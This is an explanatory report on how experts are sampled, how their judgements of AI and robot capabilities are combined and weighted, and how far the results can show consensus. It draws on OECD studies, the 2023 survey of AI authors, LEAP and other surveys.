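# Expert judgement of what AI and robots can do: sampling experts, combining their answers and measuring consensus

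## What are experts asked about AI and robots, and why ask them?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting specialists' judgements where data are missing or incomplete. Governments, economists and forecasters use it to find out which human tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots can do now and which they may soon do, because tests of machines cover only part of human work. The answers inform estimates of how jobs will change and advice on what schools should teach.

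In July 2022 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked 12 computer scientists about a task from an American practical examination for nurses, in which the candidate moves a stroke patient whose right side is paralysed from a bed to a wheelchair and back. According to Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, the nurse must know the equipment, check who the patient is, explain what is about to happen, follow hygiene rules and keep the patient's body properly aligned. The OECD asked each expert, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" They could answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, or choose "Don't know". Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that most thought AI was not ready for a large part of the task. Their comments focused on the subtle movements, the sense of touch and sight required, and the conversation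 with the patient. They also had a general worry about the safety of robots that handle human bodies.

No benchmark (a standard set of test problems on which systems receive a score) settles what AI and robots can do. Language models do well on written professional examinations. Staneva and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in which GPT-4 scored 83.4% on a written neurosurgery paper, against an average of 73.7% for human candidates. But such a score is not evidence that a machine can take the weight of someone who cannot support one side of the body. Robot tests of grasping or walking are more relevant, though each isolates one component, and in a chain of movements a small early error makes the later steps worse. A person's success on one test is fair evidence that they can do related tasks, but Staneva and colleagues warn against assuming the same of machines.

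A proper trial would need a robot, patients or convincing stand-ins with a range of body types, different beds, and a decision about how many falls are tolerable. Even then, if that robot failed, another existing machine might do better. Until someone runs such trials, the best evidence is the opinion of people who know the technology.

### Capability, forecast and automation

Experts make a capability judgement when they say whether existing technology can move the patient. The OECD defined "existing" broadly. Kalamova reports that experts could count any technique whose strengths and limits were already described in the research literature, even if nobody had used it in practice. They could also allow for some applied research to adapt it to the new job. They were to judge the result, not whether the machine copied the nurse's steps. Under these rules, an expert could answer "yes" even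 if no hospital had such a robot.

Asking when a suitable robot will exist calls for a forecast, which is a probability or a date for something that has not happened yet. Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, compare two results from a 2023 survey of published AI researchers. The middle estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment on top of capability. Wording may explain some of the 69-year gap, but by their account it can shift estimates by only ten to fifteen years. Both forecasts are also old by the standards of the field. By early 2026, prediction markets and models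 built on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Some organisations decline to give a date. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sets out four scenarios it treats as plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

Whether hospitals will hand the task to machines depends on more than engineering. In labour economists' models, a firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025, *AI and jobs*). A robot that can lift patients safely may therefore stay in the laboratory because it costs more than a nurse's time. The law may also forbid its use without a nurse present, or patients may refuse it. Even when machines take over some tasks, employment can grow if they make a service cheaper and people buy much more of it.

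Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that published measures of "exposure to AI" assess whether automating a task is technically feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast it happens. The figures are therefore easy to misread as forecasts. In 2026 the OECD published its own exposure measure, which compares what AI can currently do with what each occupation requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD stressed that the measure is not a prediction of automation or job loss. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* also raises the question of whether society wants AI to carry out a particular task at all, which engineers cannot settle.

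Whom to ask depends on the question. A roboticist can judge the lift but has no special knowledge of hospital budgets or liability law. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners recruited 69 economists alongside 52 specialists from AI industry and policy to make predictions about the economy. They also included 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public.

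### What tests miss and what experts miss

A direct measure is a result from running a system on a standardised test. In *Overview*, Staneva gives the examples of ImageNet, a collection of pictures for systems to classify, and RoboCup, a football competition for robots. Expert surveys are indirect measures, which in her account ultimately rest on direct ones. A roboticist who doubts that a machine can move a patient is reasoning from what they have seen or read about other machines lifting other loads. Expert judgement thus extends test evidence to untested cases, and the evidence constrains the answer less the more those cases differ from the tested ones.

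Direct measures are more objective, but they mostly cover what interests researchers. The OECD's *Setting the stage* notes that they exist mainly where research and development are active, and that they leave out tasks too easy or too hard for current systems. A nurse does many tasks of both kinds in a working day. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to separate them, and that test questions leak into developers' training data. A high score may then reflect memorised answers. Even a sound score can be hard to interpret, since many benchmarks offer no comparison with people, and a system can excel on a test yet fail at slightly different tasks.

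The main advantage of asking experts is that they can be asked about any task, including the patient transfer, but this means they can also rate tasks they know little about. Several of the OECD's computer scientists were unfamiliar with the occupations they were rating, and Kalamova reports that some searched the internet for explanations of nursing and cosmetic procedures before answering. Experts' knowledge of machines also goes out of date. The 2022 ratings came a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and in later meetings experts told the OECD that ChatGPT had narrowed some of the gaps they had seen in language and reasoning. The ratings therefore show what experts thought in 2022, and are now least reliable for the parts of the patient transfer that consist of talking.

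Using tests written for humans, as the OECD did, removes some of the vagueness, because examination questions are specific and the scores of human candidates allow a comparison. But the people who write these tests take for granted whatever nearly all humans can do. *Setting the stage* gives the example of counting objects in a picture, which tests a person's ability to count but also tests whether a machine can recognise the objects.

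### The OECD's project on AI and skills

The OECD has tried both kinds of evidence at length in its project AI and the Future of Skills. The project aims to give policy makers a few regularly updated measures of what AI can do compared with people. Staneva likens them to inflation or unemployment rates, which non-experts can follow and which show when something important has changed.

The project grew out of a 2016 pilot study in which experts judged whether computers could answer questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. They placed AI at about Level 2, and more than half of adults in OECD countries score at that level or below. Expert judgement was appealing because it allowed AI to be compared with working adults on skills that benchmarks did not cover in comparable form.

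Two developments raised doubts about relying on it. In 2019 and 2020 the project reviewed existing ways of classifying and testing skills, and specialists cautioned that human tests might miss important features of machine performance. That review moved the project towards direct measures. In a repeat of the pilot in 2021, the experts' numeracy ratings diverged strongly. Some had imagined one system handling every type of question, from tables to graphs, while others had imagined a separate narrow system for each type. In 2021 and 2022 the OECD therefore gathered more expert ratings on education tests, gathered ratings of occupational tasks such as the patient transfer, and commissioned research on how to select and combine benchmark results.

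Benchmarks could not cover every ability either. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, describe nine areas of ability, including language, social interaction and manipulation, on five-level scales. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that many of these areas have no formal tests comparing AI with humans. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. The OECD used the evidence it could find and had experts fill the gaps, especially at the upper levels of the scales. This seems sensible, though it relies most on expert judgement where there is least evidence to check it against. The published ratings date from November 2024. For 2026, the OECD planned regular updates and a monthly survey of experts on capabilities that public benchmarks do not assess.

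Other projects besides the OECD's also draw on expert judgement. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, a widely cited figure based on researchers' labels for 70 occupations. Since 2016 a series of surveys has asked published AI researchers for forecasts. Standing panels, which survey the same people repeatedly or keep a group in place, are newer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, set up to assess the evidence on AI, issued its *Preliminary Report* in 2026.

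### From choosing people to reporting a result

In these studies, a sample is the part of a larger group that answered, for instance 12 of the many thousands of researchers who work on AI and robots. A probability is how likely someone thinks a statement is to be true, from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true). On the OECD's scale, 25% for the patient transfer means that AI probably cannot do it, not that a robot would succeed with one patient in four.

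The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose four of 12 experts say 0%, five say 25%, one says 50% and two say 75%. The median is 25%, and the mean, or ordinary average, is about 27%. The spread describes how far apart the answers are, here from 0% to 75%. It deserves as much attention as the median and mean, because they can be the same whether experts disagree or are all unsure. If six experts say 0% and six say 100%, the mean and median are both 50%, just as they would be if all 12 had said "maybe" (50%). In the 2022 study, the experts' personal averages over all 13 tasks ranged from 30% to 73%, with ten of the 12 between 40% and 60%.

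Agreement is how close the recorded answers are within a group of respondents. Consensus is the broader claim that a large majority of the researchers in a defined field hold the same view on a defined question. Nine of the 12 invented experts lean towards "no", which is fair agreement among those 12. It would be weak evidence about robotics researchers in general unless the 12 resembled them.

Going from a list of experts to a statement about their field takes several steps, and later steps usually don't correct earlier mistakes. For example, if some roboticists are not invited to take part, no method of averaging the answers can recover their opinions.

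| Step | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to invite | Only four of the OECD's 12 experts in 2022 specialised in robotics, although handling a body is a central difficulty of the patient transfer. |
| Getting replies | People who ignore the invitation may hold different views from those who answer (non-response bias). |
| Describing the task | One expert pictures a humanoid robot nurse and another a special-purpose lifting device, so they rate different things. |
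| Collecting answers | In an open discussion a confident speaker may pull the others along. |
| Combining answers | An average of 50% hides a group split between "yes" and "no". |
| Measuring agreement | Kalamova treats seven matching answers out of 12 as "full consensus", counting both 0% and 25% as "no". |
| Reporting the result | Readers take a judgement about what machines can do for a forecast of job losses. |

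## Who counts as an expert, and how can a sample represent the field?

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what robotics researchers think about the patient transfer. If it wanted nurses' views, it could pick names from the register of licensed nurses, but AI and robotics have no such register. Whoever runs the study must decide who counts as an expert and how to find them, and both choices affect the result.

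### Whom each definition leaves out

Most large surveys treat published authors as experts, because research papers come with names and often with email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2023 survey that produced the forecasts of 2047 and 2116. The organisers tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. This rule is easy to check and gives the organisers little room to favour people they know. But all six outlets cover machine learning or AI in general. A roboticist who publishes only at robotics conferences would not have received an invitation, even though they may know more about lifting bodies than most of those who did. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company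 Hugging Face, similarly criticised the list for leaving out two leading conferences on AI and ethics.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) drew a broader sample from researchers who wrote papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, under four headings (AI, machine learning, computer vision and language). Researchers in companies and government also post there, and the list includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Some of these people work less closely with the technology. Of the respondents, 75% said their job "mostly" involved AI, and another 20% said "somewhat". Roboticists are again included only if they wrote papers posted under one of the chosen headings, since O'Donovan and colleagues did not use arXiv's separate robotics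 heading.

People can qualify as experts by giving a talk as well as by writing a paper. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew its experts from a list of authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Some were academic meetings, including the two ethics conferences that Mitchell missed, and others were trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Pew says it wanted people who know about business uses and social effects as well as technical topics. It surveyed only people living in the United States.

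Engineers who build systems but neither publish nor speak in public are missing from all these lists. This matters for capability judgements because they may have seen machines that nobody outside their company has. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, looked for them among the named contributors to the largest AI models and the staff of heavily funded AI companies. Getting such people to answer is harder than finding them. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who ran a recruitment experiment for the OECD, report that computer scientists in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and might want more money than academics.

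Nurses are experts too, because they can explain what moving a patient safely involves and which shortcuts would hurt the patient, but most cannot say whether a robot could do it. Baret and colleagues wanted people from outside computer science, such as organisational psychologists, to clarify what a test demands of humans. It seems right to have job specialists help write and explain the task, and to leave rating the machine to people who understand the technology.

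Language and country affect who is sampled under all these definitions. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English. Their respondents named 92 countries, but 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China. About 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, most of them in China or India. In the 2023 survey, the region of undergraduate study was known for 1,609 of those who forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task, and only 72 of those 1,609 had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. An engineer at a Japanese robot maker who writes for Japanese journals would probably be missing from every list described here.

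### Building a sample step by step

The organisers should define the population in writing before they look at any list. For the patient transfer, the population might be everyone who has worked in the past three years on robots that handle heavy or fragile objects, in any country and any kind of organisation. Without a definition, the population becomes whoever is on the most convenient list, and readers cannot tell who is missing.

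A sampling frame is the list from which the organisers choose people to invite. No single frame covers the robot builders, so a careful study would combine several: authors at robotics conferences, inventors named on patents, members of national engineering societies, authors in Chinese and Japanese journals, and technical staff of robot companies. Some people will be on more than one list. In the 2023 survey, those who opened the questionnaire had published in an average of 1.3 of the six outlets. Unless the organisers remove duplicates, people on several lists, who are probably the most prolific, have a higher chance of being selected.

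Next, the organisers divide the merged list into groups, or strata, and draw from each one separately. They can sensibly divide it by country, sector and research tradition (such as training neural networks, working on logical reasoning or building robots). Suppose the list holds 9,000 machine-learning researchers and 1,000 roboticists. A random draw of 500 from the whole list would include about 50 roboticists, too few to say much about them. Drawing 250 from each group solves this. To estimate results for the whole list, the organisers then count each machine-learning researcher's answer as 36 people's and each roboticist's as four people's.

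The draw within each stratum should be random, so that neither fame nor friendship with the organisers affects who is invited. A random draw makes the sample resemble the list, but doesn't correct for differences between the list and the field. O'Donovan and colleagues picked 99,516 people at random from 165,226 authors, but still describe their approach as purposive and convenience sampling.

Many people will ignore the first email. Reminders help, but they mostly bring in people who were nearly willing to answer anyway. To learn about the rest, the organisers can take a small random sample of those who haven't replied and try much harder to get answers from them, with phone calls, a shorter questionnaire or more money. Suppose 15% of those invited answer at first, and 60% of them say yes to a question. The organisers then select 200 of the others at random and persuade nearly all of them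 to reply, and 40% say yes. The best estimate for everyone invited is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 40%, or 43%, which is 17 points lower than the figure from the first replies alone.

### Weighting the answers

Weighting corrects for some groups being more likely to respond than others. Suppose a field is 60% university researchers and 40% company researchers, but of 1,000 respondents, 800 are from universities and 200 are from companies. If 30% of the university respondents (240 people) and 60% of the company respondents (120 people) say yes, the raw share saying yes is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%.

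Each person's weight is their group's share of the field divided by its share of the respondents:

- X: 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75
- Y: 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2

The weighted number of yes answers is 240 × 0.75 + 120 × 2 = 420, so the weighted share is 42%. The raw figure was too low because the group more likely to say yes was half as common among respondents as in the field.

This weighting reduces precision, since the result now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard formula for the size of an equally precise unweighted sample divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.75² + 200 × 2²) = 800, so the 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 800 unweighted ones.

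To weight a sample so that it matches the field, the organisers need to know what share of the field each group makes up, and for AI they usually don't. Pew Research Center left its expert answers unweighted because it had no definitive figures on the make-up of the population, and it warns that the results represent only the people who replied. Even with good figures, weighting works only if the people in each group who answered think like those who did not. If only the most enthusiastic company researchers reply, doubling their weight makes the result worse.

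### What silence leaves open

Researchers can calculate how large non-response bias could be without assuming anything about non-respondents' views. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who say yes. The share of the whole population who would say yes lies between *r* × *p*, if every non-respondent would say no, and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*), if every non-respondent would say yes.

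With a 15% response rate and 60% of respondents saying yes, the lower bound is 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% and the upper bound is 9% + 85% = 94%. The gap between them is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so doubling the number of invitations at the same rate would not narrow it. When fewer than half reply, the bounds on a median are even less informative, because the missing answers could put it anywhere on the scale.

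The margin of error usually reported with a survey covers chance variation in who was sampled, but not the views of those who never answered. Pew Research Center gives a margin of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points for its 1,013 experts. About 13% of the people it emailed took part, so without assumptions about the other 87%, the share of the whole group holding a given view could fall anywhere in a range 87 points wide.

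Nobody seriously expects all non-respondents to hold the same view, and modest assumptions about them narrow the range quickly. If non-respondents in the first example differ from respondents by no more than ten percentage points, the overall share answering yes lies between 51.5% and 68.5%. Disputes about a survey's response rate are therefore disputes about how much non-respondents might differ from respondents, and any evidence on that is more useful than extra respondents.

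### How organisers have recruited in practice

| Study | People approached | Answers | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (2023 survey) | 18,459 working email addresses | 2,778 | 15% | $50 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% | None |
| Pew Research Center | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% | $25 |
| Baret and colleagues (experienced experts) | 170 | 18 | 11% | Nothing to €800, by group |
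| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | 4,013 people on its lists | 280 | 7% | About $167 per survey |

The shares depend on which invitations and responses one counts. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% in the table counts only the answers they analysed. Grace and colleagues exclude the 1,607 addresses that bounced. Their rate would be about 18% if they also counted everyone who opened their questionnaire.

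For their 2023 survey of published AI researchers, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. As a test, they offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about AI's dangers. To keep the survey short (a median of about 16 minutes), they put most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so many results are based on answers from far fewer than the 2,778 people who responded.

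Grace and colleagues also checked who had replied, using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The team concluded that there was no evidence of strong participation bias, partly because most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with the answers they tested. Few surveys of AI researchers make such a check. However, public information about where people work does not show what non-respondents think. The shortfall of industry staff is also a concern because companies increasingly develop the technology the survey covers.

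**Pew's conference sample.** Pew Research Center received very few answers to its first 600 invitations in August 2024, so it waited until the academic year had begun. It also tested a $25 gift card on half of a further 400 people, then offered the card to everyone. Unlike Grace and colleagues, it rewrote its invitation to stress the topic's importance. That may raise the number of replies, but it could also attract people who already care about the subject.

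Recruiting experts for the OECD's experiment was harder, because Baret and colleagues were asking computer scientists to work through a long set of science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and judge whether AI could answer each one. They relied mainly on snowballing, in which experts already in the study recommend others. This produced 119 names, and searches of laboratory websites, conference lists and organisations added 51. The 170 people, 111 men and 59 women, came from 19 countries.

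The first email asked experienced scientists only whether they were interested. The OECD randomly divided the 44 who replied into four groups of 11. It offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a future report, the third both, and the fourth nothing. Offering both worked best. More than half of those offered only money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. With 11 people per group, the results indicate little more than the direction of the effect. Respondents later said their main reason for taking part was interest in the assessment, though the experiment suggests that money mattered more.

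The survey was completed by 18 of the 170 experienced experts and 15 of the 19 graduate students, whom the OECD had offered €250 each, so students made up nearly half of the new respondents. Response did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between referred and other experts. Baret and colleagues stress the value of referrals because 77% of the experts who answered the first email had come through one, but so had 70% of the people invited. Another drawback of snowballing is that people tend to recommend colleagues who work on similar things. Weighting cannot fully correct the result, because nobody can calculate the chance that a given researcher will be recommended.

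LEAP sought prominent people whom policy makers would be likely to consult, rather than the average researcher. It built separate lists of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The industry list was the hardest to recruit from. About one in 29 people on it took part (57 of 1,640), compared with about one in nine on the policy list. Invited experts could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

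Each month, panel members receive five or six forecasting questions with background data and exact rules for deciding the outcomes. They give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. A full year's participation earns $2,000, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Organisers also have to retain the experts they recruit. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by only 4% before the third. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a question from the first round was repeated in the eighth. Such comparisons are safest among people who answered both times, since a change in the panel's membership can otherwise be mistaken for a change in opinion.

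*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares the people invited with those who answered. Twenty-eight percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on the original lists, a figure based on a deliberately broad definition. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the original lists but only 8% of respondents.

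The organisers corrected for this with raking, a method common in opinion polls. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the target on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all match closely. The organisers raked on age, experience, gender, continent, education and both of the affiliations above. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism counted for 12% and laboratory staff for 16%. The main results hardly changed, so the imbalances the organisers could measure had little effect on them. But the target was their own invitation list, in which 60% of people lived in North America. The organisers also chose to weight the four professional groups equally rather than by their shares of the field.

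### The dispute over the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey made headlines because half of its respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5% or more. Scientific American reported researchers' doubts about the sample and the questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, and some researchers suspected this had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most unsolicited requests for extra work. She suspected such surveys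 attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

The organisers' figures support part of Mitchell's suspicion, since highly cited researchers responded less often. AI Impacts replies to the concern about funding in its *FAQ*, saying that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias. Katja Grace, who led the survey, also told Scientific American that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction. These replies don't settle whether the funders' interests affected the choice of topics. But funding alone is a poor guide to which survey to believe, since Open Philanthropy also helped pay for LEAP.

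AI Impacts has better evidence on self-selection. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit partway through in protest. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the question on extinction, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little.

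That last result is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the headline number. It is much weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they found the subject misguided, as Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. In one version of the question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, that share would fall to about 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, since those people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, but it shows that the median is sensitive to missing answers. About 15,000 more people never opened the questionnaire. The main reason to doubt that their views on risk kept them away is that the invitation did not mention it.

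A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested instead picking perhaps 4,000 people at random and offering them $100 each. Paying 2,778 people $50 costs about $139,000, which would cover 1,389 replies at $100, a 35% response rate from 4,000 people. Halving the number of replies would widen the ordinary margin of error from about 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, but the range of possible results left open by people who didn't reply would shrink from 85 points to 65. The trade would be well worth making if $100 raised the response rate that far, but it might not.

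### When a small, varied panel is better

A large random sample is well suited to finding out what a field believes, but less suited to finding out whether any existing machine can do a particular job. If one roboticist has watched a machine move patients safely and 500 others have never heard of it, the majority is wrong. Baret and colleagues argue that nobody can follow all the new systems and test results across AI, and that sometimes only one or two experts know of the system that matters. Those experts need a chance to tell the others about it.

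A small group is also more practical when the tasks are long and complicated. Many of the PISA questions combine pictures with text, so the OECD could not simply send the pictures to vision specialists and the text to language specialists. It could have given each person a fraction of the questions, but that requires a large sample, which it had found too difficult to recruit. Instead, it mostly worked with a core group of 10 to 15 experts who knew the project and were willing to spend hours on it. Baret and colleagues conclude that small groups give similar overall results to larger ones, but the larger group in their own experiment had only 33 members, 15 of them students.

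Random selection works badly in a group this small. If a specialism makes up 10% of the field, a random draw of 12 people has a 28% chance of including nobody from it (0.9 to the power of 12). A purposive panel, whose members the organisers choose for their standing or variety, is better. For the patient transfer, that would mean people who work on lifting, touch sensing, speech and the safety of machines near humans, from several countries and from companies as well as universities. The panel should include known optimists and known doubters, with a nurse available to explain the task. The organisers should publish their reasons for each choice, because readers have no other way to judge whether the panel was picked to favour a particular answer.

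They should also avoid reporting the panel's answers as percentages of the field. Even a random sample of 12 would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. A ministry that needs both kinds of answer could have the panel gather evidence on existing machines and draft a clear description of the task, then send that description to a stratified random sample of roboticists.

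## How much do answers differ by country, research tradition and sector?

The mix of people in a sample affects the result only if groups answer differently. With two groups, the average shifts by the gap between them multiplied by the change in one group's share. If roboticists rated the patient transfer 20 points higher than machine-learning researchers did, raising the roboticists' share from 10% to 50% would raise the average by eight points (0.40 × 20). If the gap were two points, the same change would raise it by 0.8 points.

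### Country

The widest gap in the surveys of AI authors is between those educated in Asia and those educated in North America. In 2016, 352 authors at two machine-learning conferences answered a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with a first degree from Asia collectively gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted respondents' answers.

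The calculation method may make the difference look larger than it is. The team fitted a curve to each person's probabilities, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Such curves often rise slowly in later decades. Suppose one group's average reaches 50% after 30 years, when another group's is at 40% and rising by a quarter of a percentage point a year. The second group will take another 40 years to reach 50%, although the two were only ten points apart.

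The 2016 survey also asked about particular jobs. The table shows how many years respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do each one.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 | 1.1 |
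| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 | 1.6 |

People educated in Asia gave the earliest date in four of the five rows. General optimism about machines doesn't explain the whole table, though, because Europeans gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons but a date for replacing AI researchers that was 29 years earlier than any other group's. Some of this may be chance, because only 97 people answered the question about all occupations.

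The gap between Asia and North America appeared again in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people educated in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap found in 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. Question wording made a bigger difference than the 11-year gap in the 2023 survey. A random half of respondents were asked by what year the chance of this happening would reach given levels, and the rest were asked how likely it was by given years. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years.

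A different regional mix would therefore have changed the 2023 headline date only modestly. People educated in Asia made up 39% of those whose region was known. Raising their share to 60% would bring the date forward by about two years (0.21 × 11), though this calculation is only approximate for dates read off an averaged curve. Regional gaps can also depend on the question. When asked directly about human extinction or a similar loss of control, people educated in Asia gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. On a broader question that gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, the medians for Asia and North America were both 5%.

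Experts in an Asian country can be less optimistic about automation than those in a Western one. For *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 29 AI experts in the United Kingdom and 36 in Japan how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household and caring tasks could be automated. On average, the experts expected 39% within ten years, with the British experts at 42% and the Japanese at 36%. Japanese men were especially pessimistic, which the team connects to the unequal division of housework in Japan. The overall estimate therefore depends on how many experts come from each country and on how many of the Japanese experts are women.

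We can learn much less from these surveys about researchers in China, India, Africa and Latin America than the word "Asia" or the number of countries might suggest. Grace and colleagues classified people by where they took their first degree, and many of those from Asia had since moved elsewhere. The Chinese figure of 28 years therefore describes people educated in China who published at international conferences a decade ago. The regional results for 2023 combine China and India with the rest of Asia. In 2016 the Middle East, South America, Africa and Oceania had so few respondents that the team combined them. The equivalent group for 2023 had 72 people, and even if they were a random sample, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points. *IEEE survey sheds light on how AI and humanoids will affect robotics* (Wessling, 2025) covers a poll by an engineers'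 association that included Brazil, China and India, but the respondents were technology leaders, who may know little about research.

### Research tradition

Most surveys of AI authors miss roboticists, which matters if roboticists think differently. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 roboticists which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The roboticists were either authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of a professional society. The occupations were the 70 that Frey and Osborne's researchers had labelled by hand.

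The roboticists chose 29.0 occupations on average and the AI researchers 31.1. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average, was 10 to 11 occupations in both groups, about five times the gap between the two averages. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random AI researcher would choose more occupations than a random roboticist about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the fields did not differ.

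Walsh found that the difference between the number of occupations named by AI researchers and by roboticists was not statistically significant. If the two fields thought alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The fields may still differ, because Walsh's figures are compatible with AI researchers naming anywhere from 0.4 fewer occupations than roboticists to 4.6 more. Even a gap of 4.6 occupations would be less than half a standard deviation.

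Walsh also asked when computers would match or beat a typical person in most professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues compare these dates with a median of 2057 from their 2016 survey and conclude that machine-learning authors resemble the wider field. The comparison is weakened because they asked about a higher standard, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That should have produced a later date, but their median was earlier. Machine-learning authors may therefore have been more optimistic than the other two groups.

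The OECD's 2022 study points in the opposite direction from Walsh's occupation counts. Kalamova reports that the four roboticists were on average more confident than the eight other experts across the 13 tasks, but advises caution because the groups were small. The highest average, 73%, came from a roboticist, and the lowest, 30%, came from a non-roboticist. If the other ten experts had all averaged 50%, the roboticists would still have averaged about 56% and the non-roboticists 47.5%, so two people would have created a gap of about eight points. If specialism had no effect, the chance of the highest rater being a roboticist and the lowest not being one would be 4/12 × 8/11, or 24%.

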